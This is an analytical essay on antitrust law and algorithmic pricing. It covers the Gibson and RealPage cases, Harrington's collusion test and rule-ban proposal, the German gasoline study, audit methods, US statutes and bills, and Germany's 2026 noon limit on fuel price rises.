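In January 2023, hotel guests filed *Gibson v. Cendyn* against several operators on the Las Vegas Strip and the supplier of their pricing software. They alleged that the hotels had agreed to use the same software and follow its recommendations. The district court dismissed the case in 2024, although it superficially resembled the RealPage case. The hotels had started using the software at different times over roughly a decade, and they were free to reject its recommendations. The guests also failed to allege that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data and used one hotel's data to generate recommendations for another.

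On appeal, the guests dropped the claim that the hotels had agreed with one another and argued instead that the hotels' separate licences with the supplier, taken together, restrained competition. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, rejected this in August 2025. The court reasoned that the licences did not limit how any hotel could set its prices, and that a company does not restrain trade just by buying a service that its competitors also buy. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025), this was the only federal appellate opinion on the issue at the time. The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling in 2026, which leaves it in place but does not endorse it.

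The two cases differ mainly in the data involved. In RealPage, tenants could point to confidential information that flowed from competing landlords through the software and back to them as recommended rents. This linked the landlords to one another, as a hub-and-spoke claim requires. The hotel guests could show only that competing hotels had bought the same product. In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi reads *Gibson* more broadly, as holding that competitors who subscribe to the same recommendation service engage only in conscious parallelism. That overstates the ruling, because the claim of an agreement between the hotels was no longer before the court. A future plaintiff with evidence of pooled data could still bring a hub-and-spoke claim in the western states.

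### Harrington's test for an agreement

If plaintiffs lack evidence of communication or pooled data, prices might help show whether competitors agreed to adopt the same software. Harrington derives a test from the supplier's incentives. A supplier wants to profit from selling its pricing program, unlike a company that writes one for its own use. A customer will pay at most the extra profit it earns by using the software.

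If the supplier programs high prices, its customers earn more, but a competitor that doesn't use the software gains even more because it can undercut them. Programming high prices therefore lowers what an independent buyer would pay for the software. The supplier does better to keep the average price at the competitive level and make its program useful by raising prices when demand is strong and lowering them when it is weak. If competitors have agreed to adopt the software together, the supplier no longer has to make it attractive to each of them separately. It can then act as a cartel manager and choose the prices that maximise its customers' profits.

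In the model, a company's sales are a − bp + dP, where p is its own price, P is the average price of its rivals, and a is the strength of demand. If a averages 90, b = 1, d = 0.5 and serving an extra customer costs nothing, the competitive price is 60. If companies adopt the software independently, the average price stays at 60 however many of them use it. If they coordinate and half the market has adopted, adopters charge about 70 on average, and the other companies raise their prices slightly, to about 61. If they coordinate and the whole market has adopted, the average price is 90.

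The test is therefore whether adopters' average price rises with the share of companies that have adopted. An investigator needs to know who adopted and what they charged, and must rule out other reasons prices and adoption might move together, such as differences in costs. Harrington proposes using a positive result as a plus factor alongside other evidence, and hopes it would help plaintiffs survive a motion to dismiss. But plaintiffs often cannot find out who uses the software at that stage, so they would have to infer adoption from prices, as Ershov and his co-authors did.

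### Where the gasoline study fits

Harrington describes the gasoline study as "proof of concept" for the test, because it found that adopters' prices were higher where more stations had adopted. The finding shows that an economist can carry out such a test with real prices, but showing that German stations had an agreement would require comparing customers of the same supplier. Harrington writes that a2i Systems' software was widely adopted in Germany, but a2i had told Ershov and his coauthors that it was never active there. Harrington also says the test does not work in a market with only two companies, because an agreement there has to include both and the share of adopters cannot vary. The German study's best-known results come from such markets, although the journal version added markets with three stations.

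The test also depends on the supplier choosing how high prices will be. Prices could rise with adoption, without any agreement between the stations, if separate programs learned to keep prices up or followed rules that discouraged price cuts. The German data cannot rule out either explanation. A rise in margins can support a claim that competition suffered, and a court might treat it as one plus factor. But under section 1 a plaintiff must also show that the companies agreed, and the gasoline study has no evidence on whether they did.

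Clark and Ershov discussed the American cases in 2023, when tenants had already filed more than 20 suits against RealPage. They wrote that the language of these suits and the Las Vegas case was "akin to hub-and-spoke collusion", with the algorithm as the coordinator. They did not present their German results as evidence that the defendants had colluded.

There is little sign that the study has influenced the American lawsuits. The hotel guests' petition to the Supreme Court cites *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* by Assad, Calvano and colleagues (2021), an overview whose eleven authors include all four economists who wrote the gasoline study. No complaint, agency statement, expert report or judgment in these cases is known to cite the gasoline study itself, but the dockets are far too long to rule out a citation.

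Doane and colleagues cite the study in their column on the RealPage case to contrast gasoline with apartments. They compare its 28% rise in duopoly margins with the 1.5% rise in rents and argue that coordination is more profitable where rivals have room for more customers. But the 28% is a percentage of the margin, while the 1.5% is a percentage of the full rent. On the study's average margin of 8.3 cents per litre, a 28% rise is about 2.3 cents, or 1.7% of the pump price. The two effects on price are therefore about equally large, so the comparison does not support their argument about spare capacity, though the argument may still be right.

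### Separately run algorithms

The plaintiffs in all these cases could point to a common supplier, so none of the courts had to decide how the law treats competitors whose separate programs learn to keep prices high. The closest US ruling concerns Project Nessie, an Amazon algorithm. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that Nessie raised prices where it predicted that other shops would follow. Sethi reports that the court let the commission's claim proceed but treated Nessie as the conduct of one company. To challenge it under its own statute, which prohibits unfair methods of competition, the commission had to show anticompetitive intent. That reasoning does not support a section 1 claim, which requires an agreement between at least two parties.

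Most scholars assume that separately run algorithms escape section 1 for this reason. Sethi disagrees, arguing that courts tolerate tacit collusion between people because they cannot reliably tell it from ordinary competition and have no sensible remedy for it. Judges cannot order a company to ignore its rivals' prices, but they could order it to stop using a program that punishes price cuts, and experts could test whether the program does so. This is a serious argument for changing how courts interpret "agreement", but the *Gibson* and Nessie rulings give it little support. As courts now apply it, section 1, like Article 101, probably does not cover separate programs that react only to public prices.

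## Proposals for audits, liability and price rules

Ershov has published his policy proposals with co-authors, and only one of the proposals is a firm recommendation. In 2023, Clark and Ershov wrote that authorities in Germany and elsewhere should at least take a census of the pricing software that petrol stations use. A census would show who supplies the software and whether neighbouring stations run the same program, which the gasoline study could not establish. Authorities can concentrate on the suppliers if margins rise mainly where neighbours share one, but they need to examine how the programs respond to one another if margins rise as much where neighbours use separate programs.

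Clark and Ershov raised two other ideas more tentatively. Authorities could test worrying algorithms in simulated markets before companies use them, and flag any that keep prices high by retaliating against price cuts. Authorities could also look for collusive pricing rules in a program's code, rather than for communication between companies, and ban those rules. Clark and Ershov credit the second idea to other economists, including Harrington.

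The 2021 overview by Assad, Calvano, Ershov and eight other economists also called for a census. They described giving regulators access to algorithms and their training data as an "intriguing possibility". But companies customise their software, and how a program behaves depends on the rivals it faces. The economists thought it was too early for concrete policy prescriptions and advised regulators to move cautiously. They warned that a ban on pricing algorithms could leave consumers worse off and would be nearly unenforceable.

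Three of the eleven, not including Ershov, had also tested a remedy that requires no finding of fault. In their simulated online marketplace, the platform showed shoppers only the cheapest products, which had mixed success when sellers cared a lot about future profits. A second version worked better, lowering prices substantially under a wide range of conditions. It let a seller that cut its price keep a prominent position in later periods even if rivals then undercut it slightly, so retaliation did less damage.

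### Harrington's ban on certain pricing rules

In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2019) proposes banning certain pricing rules, whether or not anyone agreed to use them. He defines collusion as a scheme in which companies reward one another for keeping prices high and punish one another for cutting them. When people set prices, the scheme exists only in their heads, so courts look for the communication that created it. A pricing program's rule, however, is in its code, where an investigator can in principle find it.

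An investigator could prove a violation by reading the code or by feeding data into the program and recording the prices it sets. Reading the code can work for Q-learning, which stores a value for every combination of price and market situation. It rarely works for deep neural networks, because their code does not reveal the reason for a price. Feeding in data works for both, but nobody can try every input, and the program may have changed since the period under suspicion. Harrington suggests varying only the rivals' prices, under a representative sample of cost and demand conditions.

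Deciding which pricing rules to ban is harder. Harrington would judge a ban by its likelihood ratio, the probability that it catches a collusive program divided by the probability that it catches a competitive one. Suppose a ban catches 80% of collusive programs and 10% of competitive ones, for a ratio of 8. If 50 programs out of 1,000 are collusive, the ban catches 40 of them and 95 competitive ones, so about 70% of the programs it catches are competitive. A narrower ban would catch fewer competitive programs but miss more collusive ones.

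Harrington expects the conflict with efficiency to be manageable. Pricing software helps companies estimate demand, adjust quickly to new conditions and tailor prices to customers. None of this requires influencing rivals' future prices, which is the purpose of a collusive scheme. He presents this as a first impression and proposes research to check it. Economists would run learning programs in simulated markets and identify features that appear only when prices end up above the competitive level. They would then repeat the simulations with those features banned, to see whether the ban makes high prices rarer without distorting competitive ones.

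Harrington suggests using the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair methods of competition as the legal basis, because section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. The Nessie ruling makes this harder, since the commission had to show anticompetitive intent. A manager who bought a learning program without knowing what it would learn may not have had that intent.

### Testing a program that matches price cuts

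Suppose two neighbouring petrol stations both charge €1.40 per litre. An investigator enters a rival price of €1.38 into one station's pricing program, and the program matches the cut at once. If the investigator enters €1.42 instead, the program stays at €1.40. The gasoline study found a similar asymmetry in duopolies where both stations had adopted algorithmic pricing.

The table shows what the program's choices earn if a litre costs the station €1.30 or €1.24, including tax.

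| Rival's price | Program's choice | Alternative | Hourly profit at a cost of €1.30: choice / alternative | Hourly profit at a cost of €1.24: choice / alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1.38 | match | stay at €1.40 | €8.00 / €7.80 | €14.00 / €12.48 |
| €1.42 | stay at €1.40 | follow | €12.20 / €12.00 | €19.52 / €18.00 |
| €1.40 | stay at €1.40 | undercut by 2 cents | €10.00 / €9.76 | €16.00 / €17.08 |

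At either cost, matching the cut earns more than ignoring it, and ignoring the rise earns more than following it, so neither response proves collusion. The last row, where the rival has not moved, is more informative. At a cost of €1.30, the program would gain nothing by undercutting. At a cost of €1.24, staying at €1.40 earns it €1.08 an hour less than undercutting would. Staying still makes sense if the rival would match a cut, because a matched cut would leave both stations earning €14 an hour instead of €16.

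Knowing the station's costs therefore helps more than watching how it responds to cuts. But a program that had never tried €1.38 would also stay at €1.40. To tell whether the program stays there because cuts brought retaliation or because it explores too little, the investigator could let it learn against a simulated rival that never responds. It should learn to undercut only in the first case.

Another test is to give the program two price histories that end with the same prices, costs and demand. In one, the rival has always charged €1.40, and in the other, it cut its price yesterday and has since returned to €1.40. A program that reacts only to current conditions will set the same price in both cases, while one that punishes past cuts may keep its price low for a while in the second. The test would not detect a program that matches the rival's current price, even though matching also makes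 cuts unprofitable. Human shopkeepers match prices too, so a ban that covered matching would prohibit much ordinary behaviour.

### What audits can miss

Programs can also produce collusive prices without reward or punishment. Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes without Collusion*, model two sellers whose software maximises only current profit and treats the rival's price as outside its influence. Each program estimates whether the rival's price tends to move with its own. Random shocks occasionally push both prices in the same direction, and each program then wrongly infers that the rival's price follows its own.

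With the demand figures from Harrington's test for an agreement (sales of 90 − p + 0.5P), a program that estimates no link between the prices charges 60, the competitive price. A program that assumes its rival matches it cent for cent calculates that its best price is 90, the monopoly price. As both programs raise their prices, the data seem to confirm this mistaken assumption. Eventually the link disappears and prices fall back, in a pattern that looks like a cartel followed by a price war. These episodes are rare but recurrent, and they disappear as the number of sellers grows.

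Cho and Williams conclude that a joint price rise is not evidence of collusion without further information, such as how the algorithm works. Their result supports inspecting the programs. It also exposes a gap in Harrington's ban, under which both programs would probably be legal even though customers had paid monopoly prices.

Another kind of audit avoids this gap by measuring regret, the extra profit a seller would have earned by consistently replacing one price with another. In the petrol example, staying at €1.40 when the cost is €1.24 produces a regret of €1.08 an hour. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a statistical test that needs only data on the program's behaviour, not its source code. The test passes programs whose regret is below a chosen limit and fails those whose regret is more than twice that limit.

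The test may need an enormous amount of data. The number of pricing rounds needed to guarantee a reliable result grows with (kp/ar)², where k is the number of possible prices, p the highest price, a the minimum probability with which the program tries each price, and r the regret limit. With ten prices, a 1% chance of trying each one and a limit of 5% of the highest price, this term is 400 million. This worst-case figure leaves out other factors, and a real audit might need much less data. Still, a petrol station that changes its price ten times a day would produce fewer than 4,000 observations a year. An authority could generate data faster by running a copy of the program in a simulation, but the test was supposed to work without access to the program.

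Estimating a seller's costs from outside is a further difficulty, as in the petrol example. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) reports experiments in which a regulator who knew very little about a seller's costs could miss prices above the competitive level. A petrol station's costs are easier to estimate than a hotel's or online shop's because wholesale petrol prices are available.

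Simulations used to test pricing software before anyone uses it may not resemble the market. Bichler and colleagues cite work in which programs that had learned to collude in one environment stopped colluding when researchers moved them to another. A simulated test could therefore flag a program that would be harmless in practice. It could also pass a program that later learns to collude, so authorities would have to repeat the test.

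Audits are expensive, but authorities have carried them out. The OECD describes an Australian consumer protection case against the hotel comparison site Trivago, in which the authority's data scientists read the code line by line. The two sides' experts disagreed about which inputs mattered most, but agreed that the top offer was not the cheapest in 66% of listings. Trivago eventually paid a fine of 44.7 million Australian dollars. The OECD notes that collusion would be harder to establish, because current methods are better at explaining one company's algorithm than coordination between several. To partly address the cost of audits, Harrington suggests that companies could test their own programs regularly once the law defined a prohibited rule.

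It makes sense to begin with the census and with tests in markets where prices have already raised suspicion. Requiring every seller to get approval for its software would cost far more, and there is too little evidence from outside petrol retailing to justify it.

### Who should be liable

Germany's Monopolies Commission, an independent body that advises the federal government, considered changes to liability in 2018. According to Clark and Ershov, it wanted more monitoring first and suggested two possible reforms if evidence showed that algorithms were making markets more collusive. One would reverse the burden of proof after an infringement, so that the company would have to show that its algorithm had not contributed to it. The other would extend liability under Article 101 to outsiders who supply the technical expertise.

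Under the first reform, an authority would not have to reconstruct how a complicated program worked. But the reform presupposes prohibited conduct, so it would not by itself make tacit collusion illegal. It could also penalise a company whose neural network nobody can explain, even if there was no wrongdoing. The second would put responsibility on the people best able to change the software. It would matter most if neighbouring stations shared a supplier, which is another reason to take the census first.

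A wider definition of agreement would address tacit collusion directly. The OECD and the European Union have discussed definitions that would cover algorithms coordinating without communicating in the usual sense. Harrington doubts that courts would accept this under current American law, because an agreement requires mutual understanding and the managers in his example do not know what their programs will learn. He cites the philosopher John Searle's argument that following formal rules is not understanding, and adds that even a program that understood its own actions would also have to understand its rival's intentions.

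If legislators dropped the requirement of mutual understanding, they would need another way to separate unlawful coordination from ordinary reactions to a rival's price. Otherwise the new definition of agreement could cover two station managers who watch each other's signs. Harrington's approach is more precise because it specifies the forbidden conduct without redefining agreement, but that advantage depends on economists finding a pricing rule worth banning.

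### American statutes and bills

American legislators have focused on software that several competitors share. California amended its cartel law in October 2025, effective January 2026, to cover any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more parties that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. Companies may not use or distribute one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coerce others into adopting its recommendations. The amendment also makes it easier to bring a case under the cartel law, because the complaint must make an agreement plausible but need not allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

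California's definition covers more than confidential data, so in that respect it is broader than RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department. But the main prohibition requires a conspiracy, and the definition does not cover separate programs that react to each other's public prices.

New York passed a narrower law on rents in the same month. It covers software that collects and processes information from several landlords and recommends rents, and it applies to the software's suppliers as well as to landlords. The law treats using such software as a way of coordinating, so the state has to do much less to prove contact between landlords.

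US Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act in February 2024 and again in January 2025. Cho and Williams explain that the bill focuses on algorithms that use competitors' non-public data. It would ban the use of such data in pricing algorithms, let courts presume an agreement where competitors share sensitive information through an algorithm, and give enforcers the power to audit pricing algorithms. Congress had not passed the bill when California and New York acted.

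The bill's audit power comes closest to what Ershov and his co-authors have discussed. Its ban would do little about the conduct in the gasoline study, because that conduct requires only public prices.

### Germany's limit on price rises

Since 1 April 2026, German petrol stations have been allowed to raise prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time. Rengier and Preetz (2026), in *Tackling High Fuel Prices*, report that violators face fines of up to €100,000. Both are lawyers who advised a major oil company while parliament was considering the law.

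An authority can enforce this rule without proving an agreement or even knowing whether a station uses software, because each station must obey it regardless of what its rivals do. The public price database records the time of every change, so the authority can use it to identify violations, such as a price rise at three in the afternoon.

The same package gave the Bundeskartellamt a power that could apply to algorithms more directly. If an inquiry finds that competition in a sector is not working properly, the authority may order companies to take whatever steps are necessary to reduce the problem. It no longer has to show that a company contributed significantly to it. In principle, an inquiry into petrol retailing could lead to an order to change pricing software. Rengier and Preetz expect constitutional and EU law to limit such orders. The existing fuel inquiry covers refineries and wholesalers,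 not petrol stations.

Lawmakers gave other reasons for the noon rule. A Bundestag paper on the bill cites the rise in oil prices caused by fighting in the Middle East, pump prices that had sometimes risen much faster than crude, and the Bundeskartellamt's warning about how often stations changed their prices. The gasoline study also looked at frequent price changes, which it used as a sign that a station had adopted algorithmic pricing. But the lawmakers are not known to have cited the study, and the rule is not evidence that they accepted its findings.

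The rule also lets stations respond to a price cut immediately, which is the behaviour the study found most suspicious. It may even make cutting less attractive. If a station cuts its price at 1 p.m. and its neighbour matches the cut, the station cannot raise its price again for 23 hours. Before April, both could have returned to the higher price the same day.

Prices can rise under the noon rule without any collusion. *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (2026) models a station that risks setting its price too low and being unable to raise it until the next day. If the best afternoon price is equally likely to be €1.80 or €1.90, a station that can change its price freely might start at €1.85 and adjust. Under the noon rule, it is safer to start at €1.90 and cut later if necessary, so the average price over the day is higher.

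Early evidence is consistent with this. ZEW's *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (April 2026), by economists at institutes in Mannheim and Düsseldorf, found that petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents per litre after the reform, with no significant effect on diesel. Smaller chains and independent stations raised their margins more than the large companies did, according to ZEW's summary, *The 12 O'Clock Fuel Regulation*. The overall petrol increase is larger than the 2.2 cents that the 2020 version of the gasoline study found in two-station markets where both stations had adopted algorithmic pricing. But the ZEW study covers only the first weeks of the noon rule, during an energy crisis. New controls on wholesale prices began on the same day as the noon rule, which makes the rule's effect harder to isolate.

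According to *12-Uhr-Regel* in the trade magazine Autohaus, the government's first review found that fuel had probably not become cheaper, but prices were steadier and stations now changed them only six or seven times a day. Austria has had a similar rule for 15 years, and Rengier and Preetz describe the evidence there as mixed. Some studies found benefits for drivers, others found higher margins, and a recent one found no significant effect on prices.

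Political support for the rule has weakened. In September 2026, Schleswig-Holstein brought it before the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the state governments, dpa-AFX reported in *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026). Most participants in a meeting at the economics ministry wanted to abolish the rule, according to the Bundestag's *Forderungen nach Abschaffung der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen* (2026), published on 4 December.

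When parliament was considering the law, the economist Justus Haucap suggested instead that price apps should show drivers only the cheapest stations, so that stations would compete to appear on the list, much as shops compete for the first page of Google's results. His proposal resembles the simpler of the two marketplace designs in the 2021 overview, the one with mixed results. A trial in a few regions could show whether it is enough for petrol.
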